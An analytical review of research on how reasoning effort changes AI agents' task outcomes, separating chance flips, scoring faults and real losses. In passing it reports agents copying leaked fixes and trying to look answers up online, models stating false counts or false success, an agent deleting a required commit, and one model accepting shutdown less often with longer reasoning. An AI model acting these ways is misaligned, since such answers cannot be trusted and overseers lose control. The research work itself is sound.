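Their paper doesn't give the rate of flips to expect from chance, but the excess flip rate, which removes chance flips, can be calculated from another of its tables. The table lists how often at least one of two attempts succeeds with both at the lower level, both at the higher level, or one at each (mixed). If a task's pass probabilities at the two levels are p and q, both attempts fail with probability (1 − p)² at the lower level, (1 − q)² at the higher level, and (1 − p)(1 − q) in the mixed case. Adding the two same-level failure rates and subtracting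 twice the mixed failure rate gives the average of (p − q)² over tasks, which is the expected excess flip rate. In terms of success rates, that is twice the mixed rate minus the two same-level rates.

| Model and levels | Two attempts, lower | One at each | Two attempts, higher | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna, low and xhigh | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, low and xhigh | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% | 22.5% |
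| GPT-5.6-sol, low and xhigh | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low and xhigh | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.2, high and max | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% | 0.8% |

For the first four models, going from low to xhigh clearly changed what the agent could do. Success rates rose a lot, so most of the excess presumably consists of gains. For GLM-5.2, a single task that went from always passing to always failing would account for the entire excess of 0.8%, but the any-of-four count for the same two levels includes eight losses and 18 gains, so nearly all of those flips were probably due to chance. With four attempts per level, the estimate could be off by a few points, but it supports the footnote for this pair of levels.

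The same calculation isn't possible for Sonnet's step from high to xhigh, because the table covers only low and xhigh. Some of the 12 losses in that step may be real.

### How often coding agents flip with nothing changed

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, directly measured changes in task outcomes that occur by chance. To find out whether changing a coding agent's harness matters more than rerunning it, they ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) on tasks from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, without internet access. They then reran many of the combinations unchanged.

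The hard set contains the 45 tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour. On these, the median rerun changed 13% of outcomes, or six tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching to a different model changed 26%. How often outcomes changed between reruns depended on the model. Three runs of Claude Opus 5 in one harness had different outcomes in 4.4% of task-by-task comparisons. On 445 easier tasks, 6% to 8% of outcomes changed between runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 13% changed between runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

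These rates are lower than Wang's rule of thumb predicts. For DeepSeek, which passed about 83% of the easier tasks, the rule predicts 14%, roughly twice the measured rate. For Claude Opus 5 it predicts 17%, about four times the measured rate. Using the rule for coding agents would therefore attribute too many reversals to chance. GPT-5.6-sol's result changed on 14.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks between high and xhigh effort, and under the rule chance would explain all of those changes. If GPT-5.6-sol's results vary between runs as little as DeepSeek's did, chance would explain only about half. Neither explanation can be ruled out without reruns on Terminal-Bench.

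In an appendix, Liu and Han switched reasoning off in two models on the 45 hard tasks. They report the changes from switching it off, so the table reverses them to match the definitions used here. For Qwen3.6, which ran twice in each mode, "worse" and "better" mean that a task's average over the two runs fell or rose with reasoning on. For Tencent's HY4-Preview, which ran once in each mode, they mean lost and gained tasks, respectively.

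| Model and harness | Attempts passed, off | Attempts passed, on | Tasks worse with reasoning | Tasks better with reasoning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, Claude Code | 22 of 87 | 21 of 90 | 7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3.6, mini-SWE-agent | 18 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.6, OpenCode | 16 of 86 | 15 of 88 | 7 | 5 | 0.77 |
| HY4-Preview, Claude Code | 18 of 45 | 23 of 45 | 4 | 9 | 0.27 |

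With reasoning on, HY4-Preview lost 4 of its 18 successes (22%) and gained 9 tasks. These 13 flips are 29% of the tasks, more than twice the median rate for reruns, so turning reasoning on probably had some real effect. But a typical rerun would flip six tasks, about three of them losses, so chance could account for three of the four losses. Most of the flips beyond those six were gains.

In each harness, the two-run averages of 12 of Qwen3.6's tasks changed between modes. An average of two runs can change in more ways than a single outcome, so the baseline must be higher than for single runs. If a task's pass probability is the same in both modes, its two-run averages differ 1.25 to 2 times as often as two single runs do. At the median rerun rate, chance alone would change about 8 to 12 tasks, so 12 is within the range expected by chance. Only the imbalance under mini-SWE-agent, where ten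 tasks improved with reasoning and two got worse, suggests an effect. The other two harnesses showed no detectable effect with the same weights and tasks. Correcting for the three comparisons would raise the mini-SWE-agent p-value to about 0.12.

Small samples limit all of these comparisons. If only five tasks flip between runs, all in the same direction, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Two runs on the hard set typically differ on about six tasks, so nearly every flip would have to be a loss for the test to detect harm. The sample of 44 tasks that Sun and colleagues took from SWE-Bench Pro has the same problem.

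Liu and Han also tested whether a harness that beats another on a task does so again in a second pair of runs, as it should if it is truly better at that task. Across two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which exactly one of the two harnesses solved the task in each pair of runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven, so the first pair of runs did not predict which harness would win the second. This test would also suit reasoning modes well, because it would show whether a task lost at one effort level is lost there again, but it takes at least two runs at each level.

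### Losses beyond chance in teamwork tasks

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of real losses. Its benchmark has 240 tasks in which an agent works in a small team and a teammate with scripted lines causes a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. A model's score covers only tasks it solved alone with all the facts, so most failures in the team can't come from an inability to do the underlying work. Each model attempted every team test three times.

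Wu and colleagues compared six models at the lightest available reasoning setting and at high effort. The last three columns cover tasks whose average over the three attempts changed between the two settings.

| Model | Score, lightest setting | Score, high effort | Tasks better | Tasks worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.6 | 82.2 | 41 | 22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.5 | 79.4 | 27 | 13 | 0.04 |
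| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.5 | 78.7 | 33 | 10 | below 0.001 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.0 | 76.8 | 36 | 17 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 40 | 29 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | 18 | 36 | 0.02 |

These are the most recent models with paired results in the studies discussed here, which have none for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Wu and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 only at its lowest effort setting.

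Even the five models that improved did worse on 10 to 29 tasks. Many of those declines will be noise, since one failure in three attempts is enough to lower a task's average. Across the benchmark, 79% of tests had the same result in all three attempts. For the other 21%, two of the three possible pairs of attempts differ, so about 14% of outcomes would flip between any two attempts. That is close to the 13% for coding agents on hard tasks.

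Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the exception. At high effort, twice as many of its tasks got worse as got better. Most of the decline was in tasks that test initiative, where the team needs something that is nobody's job and nobody asks the agent to act. In one, a supplier announces a price rise, and the agent has to notice that an absent colleague's order should be placed early. On the 28 initiative tasks that Kimi solved alone at both settings, it passed 52% of attempts at the lightest setting and 27% at high effort.

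Chance is a poor explanation for a drop this large. If effort had no effect and every attempt were a coin toss, which is the noisiest case, the difference between the two pass rates would have a standard error of just under 8 points, given 28 tasks and three attempts per task at each setting. The actual drop is 25 points, more than three times that. It was the largest drop among 48 combinations of model and task type, so some allowance for selection is necessary. But the real noise was almost certainly well below the coin-toss case, since most tests had the same verdict on all three attempts.

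A fall of 25 points over 28 tasks is equivalent to seven tasks going from certain success to certain failure, or nearly half of Kimi's earlier successes. If some tasks also improved, the losses were larger. Kimi also made fewer tool calls on these tasks at high effort, 54 per attempt instead of 89. The published averages make it very likely that Kimi failed some tasks at high effort that it had solved earlier, but they don't show which ones.

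The other five models moved in the opposite direction on initiative. Across all six, 46 task results improved and 19 worsened (p = 0.001). The same change of setting helped most models and hurt one, so one agent's result is a poor guide to another's.

The decline is more general in negotiation tasks, where a teammate demands a particular split of resources and threatens to leave, and the agent has to hold out for the split with the highest combined value. All six models scored lower at high effort, by 0.3 to 11.7 points, with 46 task results worse and 20 better (p = 0.002). Wu and colleagues also matched attempts by task and random seed. In 66 pairs the agent gave in only at high effort, and in 37 only at the lightest setting. The six models faced the same tasks, so their results aren't fully independent and the p-value is somewhat too low.

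Whether this is a loss depends on the scoring. An agent that gives in scores zero, while one that holds firm without reaching the best deal scores half a point. Yet across the models at their lightest settings, agreements reached after giving in still had 93% of the best possible joint value. An operator who wants a reasonable deal might not count these cases as failures.

### A task where reasoning helps almost without exception

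In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found that reasoning greatly helped an agent that has to keep track of changes. The agent moves files to an archive but must not touch locked ones. Every few turns, a background program switches one file between locked and unlocked, and reports which file changed but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history in its prompt.

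Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B each ran with reasoning on and off, using the same weights and starting states. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. Both agents also completed the whole task more often when they reasoned, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes by doing less.

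These are averages over whole runs, in which the two modes soon reach different situations. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore also had each model choose its next command at 400 saved points, from the same history in both modes and without random sampling. Qwen3-8B broke the rule 21 times without reasoning and 3 times with it, so reasoning made at most 3 of the 379 decisions that were safe without it unsafe, a loss share of no more than 0.8%. At least 18 decisions changed from unsafe to safe. For Qwen3.5-9B, the counts were 21 and 2, so at most 2 safe decisions became unsafe.

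## What causes the lost tasks: evidence from reasoning records and interventions

Reasoning turned almost none of the file-moving agents' safe decisions into unsafe ones, but nearly every other test recorded some lost tasks. A recorded loss can come from chance, faulty scoring, or a real change in what the model does when it reasons. Reruns show how much chance contributes. Telling faulty scoring from a real change requires reading what the model did, or changing one part of the test and running it again.

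A single loss can have two of these sources at once. Suppose a screen offers two correct ways to open a menu and the scorer accepts only one of them. A model that picks between them at random will pass without reasoning and fail with it in a quarter of paired tests. Faulty scoring explains why the attempt failed, while chance explains why it failed with reasoning and not without it. Most of the published evidence explains why attempts failed, which is easier to establish.

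### Valid actions that the scorer marked wrong

Zhang and colleagues read the records of all 67 AndroidControl attempts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed without reasoning and failed with it, and assigned a cause to each failure. They left out Gemini because its interface didn't return the full reasoning. The counts here come from their percentages.

| Cause of the failure | Attributed to | Lost tasks | Share |
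|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejected a valid action | benchmark | 32 | 47.8% |
| The model saw only one screen and couldn't tell what had come before | benchmark | 10 | 14.9% |
| The instruction was vague or ambiguous | benchmark | 8 | 11.9% |
| The model misread the screen | model | 7 | 10.5% |
| The reasoning was correct but the answer didn't match it | model | 6 | 8.9% |
| Wrong coordinates, faulty reasoning or an invented action | model | 4 | 6.0% |

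About 75% of the losses (50 of 67) were therefore caused by the benchmark, mostly because it accepts only the recorded action. In the ten single-screen cases, however, reasoning seems to have changed what Claude did. It sometimes tried to go back and check whether an earlier step was complete, which is sensible for an agent that can't see its own history but doesn't match a recording that only moves forward.

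If only the 17 losses attributed to the model count, reasoning reversed 1.7% of Claude's 1,015 successes on this benchmark, instead of 6.6%. The lower figure probably makes reasoning look better than it is, because Zhang and colleagues classified only the losses. The scorer also rejects valid actions when reasoning is off, so in some of Claude's 113 gained tasks, the model may have happened to pick the recorded action when reasoning was on. A fair correction would remove those gains too. The classification also has no category for chance, although some of the 67 failed attempts would presumably have passed on a rerun.

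### Passes that came from a leaked fix

Faulty scoring can create gained tasks as well as lost ones. For example, the original SWE-Bench Pro repositories still contained the published fixes, and Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 7 of 44 tasks (15.9%) at low effort and 33 of 44 (75.0%) at xhigh.

Their corrected version removes the repositories' version history and limits network access to approved package sources. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 44, calculated from their percentages, from the lowest level with reasoning on to the highest tested.

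| Model | Original, lowest to highest | Corrected, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 17 to 37 (+20) | 21 to 25 (+4) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 to 32 (+7) | 22 to 27 (+5) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 27 to 34 (+7) | 26 to 26 (0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 to 35 (+11) | 25 to 22 (−3) |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 to 31 (+2) | 24 to 19 (−5) |
| Inkling | 8 to 29 (+21) | 11 to 24 (+13) |
| Kimi K3 | 29 to 41 (+12) | 24 to 31 (+7) |
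| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26 to 37 (+11) | 24 to 32 (+8) |

Each total comes from a single run, so any one row is noisy. But without the leak, the benefit of higher effort shrank for all eight models, and their combined net gain fell by about two thirds, from 91 tasks to 29.

The agent didn't always need the published fix when it read it. At xhigh, GPT-5.6-sol solved eight tasks only in the original version and none only in the corrected one (p = 0.008), so the leak probably accounted for about eight passes, far fewer than the 33 tasks on which the agent looked at the fix. In one task from the Open Library project, GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning off wrote a working fix from the problem description in 15 model calls, for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same work, then found the published fix, copied it over its own file and confirmed that the two matched exactly, which took 27 calls and cost $1.00. Both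 runs passed.

A leak can also hide losses, because an agent that would have failed at high effort can copy the answer and pass. In the original version, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 11 more tasks at xhigh than at low effort. In the corrected version, it solved three fewer at xhigh, so it must have failed at least three tasks at xhigh that it solved at low effort.

Higher effort made GPT-5.6-sol much more likely to search for an existing solution, and the benchmark's flaw turned some of those searches into passes. Even in the corrected version, the agent tried to look up the answer online on 4 tasks at low effort and 30 at xhigh, although the restrictions blocked every attempt.

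### Answers that don't match the reasoning

In six of the 67 AndroidControl losses, Claude worked out the right action and then gave a different one, much as it did when it decided to tap the Scotch Egg recipe and then declared the task complete. These failures occurred after the reasoning had reached a good conclusion, in the step from reasoning to answer, which doesn't exist when the model answers directly.

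Senthil Kumar gives two examples in which a model planned to follow an instruction and didn't. Qwen3-4B had to write a rubric for evaluating an employee named Clarissa, using the letter i fewer than six times. In its reasoning, it checked the planned section headings letter by letter and counted five. The finished rubric ends with a note giving that count, but it contains 69, because the model hadn't allowed for the text under the headings. Qwen3-1.7B planned two poems of at least 150 words each to meet a 300-word minimum. It wrote 247 words and added a note giving the count as 300. These may be ordinary failures and not losses, since Senthil Kumar doesn't say whether either model followed its instruction with reasoning off.

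Parts of a model's reasoning can also end up in its answer. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryCode*, tested models on programming problems from fields such as finance and aerospace. With reasoning on, the models made fewer logical errors, but they misunderstood more questions, wrote needlessly complicated code and sometimes left parts of their reasoning in the final program, which broke its format. However, Zeng and colleagues describe this as a shift in the distribution of failures, and one kind of failure can make up a larger share because another has become rarer.

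### Misread screens and wrong coordinates

Claude and Gemini lost the most tasks to reasoning on ScreenSpot, where Zhang and colleagues traced nearly all the losses to wrong coordinates. Such errors were almost absent on AndroidControl, where the prompt listed the position of every element on the screen. This suggests that the models had trouble with producing coordinates, not with choosing what to tap, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

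A list of positions doesn't prevent every misreading. In one AndroidControl case, Claude correctly inferred that it needed to scroll down to see more content, but then chose to scroll up, both in its reasoning and in its answer. It may have confused the scroll direction with the direction the finger moves, which are opposite on a phone. In another case, it output a command to go to the home screen, which wasn't an allowed action.

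### Reasoning cut off at a limit

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can keep track of what people in a story believe. Its hardest benchmark, HiToM, has questions up to four levels deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks an object is. Qwen3-8B answered 55.8% of HiToM's questions correctly with reasoning off and 48.1% with it on, so with reasoning it must have failed at least 14% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

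DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on the same benchmark were mostly very long, with a large peak between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that prolonged reasoning collapses, but many of these responses may have failed because the output limit cut them off before they reached an answer. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four to five characters per token.

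Gong and colleagues also intervened by stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and making it answer. Its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score with reasoning off. So reasoning helped on these questions, but many attempts failed because of something that happened after the first 1,500 tokens. Either the model abandoned correct answers or it reached the token limit before answering. Raising the limit without forcing an early answer would distinguish the two, because only failures caused by the limit should then disappear.

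The same doubt applies to OpenAI's o3, whose accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort level to 69.3% at the highest, and to the task-by-task results for Qwen3-32B. On the four-level questions, Qwen3-32B got 58 right in both modes, 39 only without reasoning and 49 only with it. The loss share is 40%, but reasoning runs longest on these questions, so a longer limit might well recover some of the 39.

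Time limits can cut off agents in the same way. Sun and colleagues extended Terminal-Bench's time limits three- to ninefold for four open-weight models, but used the same limits at every effort level, so slower, high-effort runs were still at a disadvantage.

### More checking at higher effort

To see how effort changes an agent's behaviour, Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps of agents' runs by type, such as planning a check or running one. Of the ten broad kinds of behaviour, evaluation increased the most between the lowest and highest effort levels, with agents spending much more of their time checking their own work at high effort.

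Two Terminal-Bench tasks show how an agent can check its work and still fail. On dna-insert, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output satisfied a numerical condition, but the benchmark's check found that it didn't. On sanitize-git-repo, GLM-5.2 at maximum effort did more checking than at lower effort but also rewrote the repository's history, which removed a commit (a saved version of the code) that the benchmark required it to preserve. Each model passed the same task at a lower effort level. In both cases the agent checked its work against a different standard from the benchmark's, so more checking couldn't reveal the mismatch.

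Comparing lost tasks with other tasks doesn't support the idea that excessive checking causes the losses. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models did more checking at high effort, both on tasks they passed at both effort levels and on tasks they failed at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's checking increased more on tasks it passed at both levels (from an average of 6.6 checks to 12.3) than on tasks it failed at both (from 4.3 to 5.5).

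Both cases also come from single runs. An agent that rewrites a repository's history in one run out of ten, at any effort level, would sometimes fail a task at higher effort after completing it at lower effort, purely by chance. On DeepSWE, the benchmark with four attempts per task, GLM-5.2's reversals between high and maximum effort were about as frequent as chance would produce.

### Distraction by irrelevant detail

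In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probability statements or Python code, and must give the number of fruits, which is always two.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with reasoning off. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on questions with mathematical distractions and to about 80% on questions with code distractions. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning causes real losses. Because the model almost always passed without reasoning, few of the lost questions can be ones it had passed by luck and would have failed on a rerun. The test was also large, with 2,500 questions of each type and three attempts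 per question at each reasoning budget.

In their written reasoning, the models typically focused on the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the details. Gema and colleagues also tested part of this explanation with trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the probability of a shared birthday, then asks for the number of rooms. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. If recognition caused the failures, hiding the resemblance should help. OpenAI's o3 did become more accurate when the researchers added more irrelevant material, which made the puzzle harder to recognise.

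A second intervention helped with a different task, in which models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on hours of study, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with their actual grades in the prompt reduced both this shift and the errors.

The effect of longer reasoning also depended on how the researchers varied its length. They either asked the model for more or less reasoning, or let it set its own length, collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest when it set its own length, but asking it to reason for longer had no such effect. Logic puzzles showed a similar contrast, with a stronger and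 more consistent decline when models set their own length. Part of the link between length and failure therefore seems to arise because attempts that are already going wrong get longer.

These effects are far from universal. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school problems, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. The tasks that showed the effects were ones Gema and colleagues had designed to bring out the failure. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

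They also looked at statements relevant to safety. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. They chose this test from a larger set because its trend was unusually clear. Most of the other tests showed little or no change.

### Longer answers and exact-form rules

Some instructions get harder to follow as an answer gets longer. If a model must avoid commas, every additional word is another chance to write one. In the IFEval study by Senthil Kumar, reasoning lengthened the final answers of Qwen3-1.7B by an average of 67 words. If the risk of a comma were 0.2% per word, an invented figure, a 150-word answer would pass 74% of the time and a 217-word answer 65% of the time. A drop of about this size could therefore come from length alone.

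To test this, Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers that were similar in length with and without reasoning. The figures are percentage-point changes in the pass rate when reasoning is on. Precision covers exact-form rules, and Planning covers rules such as reaching a word count.

| Pairs included | Share of pairs kept | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
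| lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

Matching for length reduces the exact-form penalty from 8.5 points to about 2 and leaves most of the benefit for Planning. If small differences in length caused the remaining penalty, closer matching would reduce it further, but it doesn't. Length appears to account for most of the penalty, and something else for the rest.

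But this overstates what matching can establish, because reasoning changes the length of an answer and a failure can change it too. For example, a model told to repeat the prompt word for word before answering it may skip the repetition. It then fails with a shorter answer, and matching discards the pair because the lengths differ. The comparison leaves out this failure even though extra length did not cause it. The same happens when a model gives one response where the instruction asked for two.

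The typical change in length is also small. When the four larger Qwen3 models reasoned, their median change in answer length was between −9 and −2 words. Their average length rose by 11 to 34 words because some answers became much longer. If length does explain most of the penalty, it must do so through those unusual answers. A cleaner test would set the same target length in both modes and measure the remaining penalty.

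### Activation patching

A more direct way to look for a cause is to change the model's internal computation. For each token, every layer of a language model computes activations, which are lists of numbers that hold its intermediate results. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward component, which processes each token separately. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from a run that passed into a run that failed. If the failed run then passes, the copied activations presumably contained something that affected the outcome.

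Senthil Kumar applied this to flipped instructions in four sizes of Qwen3. For Precision instructions, the flips were losses, so the study copied activations from the successful run with reasoning off into the failed run with reasoning on. For Planning instructions, the flips were gains, so the copying went in the opposite direction. Each patch replaced the output of one component in one layer while the model read the prompt, and the model then wrote its whole response again.

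At least one patch restored 81 of the 156 Precision flips (52%) and 18 of the 59 Planning flips (31%). Senthil Kumar considers these results consistent with the idea that a model often has what it needs for exact-form rules once it has read the prompt, while the benefits for Planning depend more on the reasoning text.

This interpretation has a serious problem. Qwen3's activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts for the two modes are identical until the end, where the off mode adds an empty reasoning block, and the patches covered only the positions that both prompts share. The activations at those positions should already be the same in both modes, apart from rounding, so each patch would have replaced activations with nearly identical ones.

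The half of the failures that turned into successes would most likely have passed on a second attempt without any patch, either because rounding changed the output or because the software differed between the main test and the patching experiment. On prompts where any patch worked, more than three quarters of all patches did, and it made almost no difference whether they went into attention or feed-forward components, or into early or late layers. Patches with a specific effect should work only in some places.

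The gap between 52% and 31% may also be due simply to response length. Reasoning was on in the failed Precision runs and off in the failed Planning runs. Responses with reasoning are longer, which gives tiny differences more chances to change the outcome. The criterion was also lenient, since only one of the 56 to 80 patches for each failure had to work.

A simple control would be to rerun the same failures with no patch, or to copy each failed run's own activations back into it, but Senthil Kumar reports neither. Without such a control, the experiment can't show where in the model the losses arise, or even that the patches did anything. If the restored cases would have recovered on a rerun anyway, then many exact-form losses are more fragile than the stable averages across random seeds suggested. Testing the original idea would require patching at positions where the two modes differ, such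 as the empty reasoning block or the reasoning text.

### Why a faulty step doesn't prove the cause

A failed attempt will usually contain a faulty step even if the task was lost by chance, so finding that step explains only how the attempt failed. Attributing the loss to the reasoning mode also requires evidence that the model fails this way more often with reasoning on.

Comparing the reasoning on lost tasks with the reasoning on passed ones is a useful first check. Suppose readers find that the model second-guessed itself in 40 of 50 lost tasks. If they find the same in 760 of 950 tasks that passed in both modes, the rate is 80% in both groups and second-guessing doesn't help explain the losses. If they find it in only 95 of the 950, it becomes a strong candidate for the cause. The readers shouldn't know which attempts passed, since a harmless detour looks like a mistake to someone who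 knows that the attempt failed. Zhang and colleagues had 948 AndroidControl attempts that Claude passed in both modes, but they classified only the 67 losses.

Senthil Kumar made a comparison of this kind, using a small search model to score how closely the reasoning dealt with the instruction. For Planning instructions, the average score was 2.82 in the 39 lost cases and 0.99 in the 557 cases that passed in both modes. The models had apparently discussed the instructions they failed to follow more than usual, perhaps because those instructions were harder, so the failures weren't due to forgetting. For Precision instructions, one scoring method gave the failures higher scores and another gave them lower ones.

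Even a clear difference in reasoning between lost and passed tasks can mislead, because a hard task can cause both long, hesitant reasoning and a wrong answer. The written reasoning may also have little influence on the answer, as when Claude reached the right conclusion and then did something else. The best evidence therefore comes from changing only the suspected cause. Sun and colleagues came close to this by removing the leaked fixes, and Gema and colleagues by disguising the famous puzzles.

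The same approach would work on a single lost task. An experimenter could take the record up to the suspicious step, correct or delete that step, and let the model continue from there many times, then do the same from the unedited record. If the pass rate is clearly higher after the edit, the step contributed to the failure. Otherwise, the mistake in that step didn't matter.

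## Deciding when a deployed agent should reason

An operator can't investigate every failure and has to choose a reasoning setting, or a rule for changing it, before the agent starts its next tasks. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. A company may rely on an agent for one weekly sales report, and if the agent starts failing at that report, new successes on other tasks don't make up for it. Sun and colleagues also point out that a user gets one run, not the average of many, and can't tell whether another setting would have done better.

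A new failure can also matter more than a new success. Staff keep checking work that an agent often gets wrong, but they tend to stop checking work it has done correctly for months, so an error there may go unnoticed until it reaches a customer.

### When accuracy rises but value falls

A hypothetical agent handles 1,000 refund requests a week. It gets 800 right with reasoning off and 820 right with reasoning on. Turning reasoning on saves $10 of staff time for each request the agent newly gets right. Each request it newly gets wrong forfeits that $10 and costs another $20, because someone has to find and correct a refund that nobody was checking.

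| | Requests | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 60 | +$10 | +$600 |
| Lost | 40 | −$30 | −$1,200 |
| Net | +20 | | −$600 |

Accuracy rises by two points, but the company is $600 a week worse off, even before paying for the extra tokens. Switching reasoning on is worthwhile only if the number of tasks gained for each one lost is higher than the cost of a lost task divided by the value of a gained one. Here the company gains 1.5 tasks for each one lost, but a lost task costs three times what a gained one is worth. In Sun and colleagues' single runs on Terminal-Bench, raising effort from low to xhigh gained about 3.7 tasks for each one lost with Claude Sonnet 5, but only about two with GPT-5.6-sol. If a lost task again cost three times what a gained one was worth, the higher effort would be worthwhile for Sonnet but not for GPT-5.6-sol.

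But this calculation counts every lost request as an effect of reasoning. Suppose two runs with reasoning off would also differ on 70 requests, 35 in each direction, and that reasoning has no effect on those. Then reasoning gained 25 requests and lost 5, which is worth $250 − $150 = $100 a week, and the company should switch it on. The same counts can support either decision, so it makes sense to measure rerun noise before pricing the outcomes.

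### A test procedure

A test that can inform the decision needs roughly these steps:

1. Take tasks from the agent's real work, including plenty that it already does reliably, since those are the ones it can lose.
2. Keep the model version, prompt, tools, harness and limits fixed, and change only the reasoning setting. Then check that the change took effect.
3. Run every task at least twice in each mode, from a clean starting state, and alternate between the modes.
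4. Report all four cells, the rerun flip rate within each mode, and the excess flip rate.
5. Break the results down by task type, using types chosen before the test.
6. Read the records of the lost tasks and check the scoring by hand. Do the same for the gained tasks.
7. Rerun the lost tasks several more times in both modes, and judge them only by the new attempts.

Experimenters can easily forget to check that the reasoning setting took effect. Without that check, a test may compare two identical conditions, as Larni and colleagues may have done with Gemma 4 31B. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that revive old software, describes a comparison of five effort levels, made after the experimenters confirmed that each level produced a different request to the provider.

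The same study shows why someone should read the failures. The experimenters chose a task in a 2D drawing engine because Claude Opus 5 appeared to get 29 of 31 operations right, which seemed to leave room for improvement. But the two failures came from defects in their checking program. Once they fixed it, all five effort levels scored 31 out of 31 and differed only in cost, with the highest level costing 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

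A breakdown by type matters because an agent's work may be concentrated in the type that gets worse. Someone whose robot mostly fetches things, for example, would care more about the drop in navigation that Peng and colleagues found than about the gains in planning. But among 20 types, one or two may look significantly worse by chance, so any type that looks worse needs a second test with new tasks.

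Rerunning only the lost tasks takes little compute and removes most of the false losses. A task with the same pass probability in both modes has less than a 0.1% chance of passing all five new attempts with reasoning off and failing all five with it on. Weaker patterns, such as four passes against two, are inconclusive, and an important task may justify 20 attempts in each mode.

### How many tasks the test needs

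For a paired test, Kotawala gives the number of tasks needed to detect a given difference in accuracy. With pass/fail results and one run per mode, the formula becomes

tasks needed = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

where f is the flip rate between modes and d is the net change, both as fractions. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a flip rate of 13%, about what an unchanged rerun produced on hard coding tasks, and a net change of two points, the result is 7.85 × 0.1296 / 0.0004, or about 2,540 tasks.

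| Flip rate | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 430 | 150 |
| 13% | 2,540 | 1,130 | 400 |
| 25% | 4,900 | 2,170 | 780 |

Most agent benchmarks are far smaller than this. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so at a 13% flip rate the test can reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more. With the 44 tasks that Sun and colleagues took from SWE-Bench Pro, the smallest change it can reliably detect is 14 points.

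Extra runs per task can reduce the number of tasks needed, but only to the extent that the flips are due to chance. If all of the 13% is chance, four runs per mode cut the requirement from about 2,540 tasks to about 640, although the total number of attempts stays the same. If every flip is a repeatable effect of reasoning, extra runs don't help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks were sampled.

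Kotawala also warns of two ways to end up with too few tasks. The first is to use a calculator designed for separate groups and then adjust its output for pairing in the most obvious way, which gives about half the correct number. In one example, the standard formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook and two widely used programs led to 515 tasks when the correct number was 1,028. The second is to ignore that related tasks provide less evidence than unrelated ones. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the benchmark to resolve, and the number rose to six after allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject. Similarly, 50 tasks from one code repository are weaker evidence than one task from each of 50 repositories.

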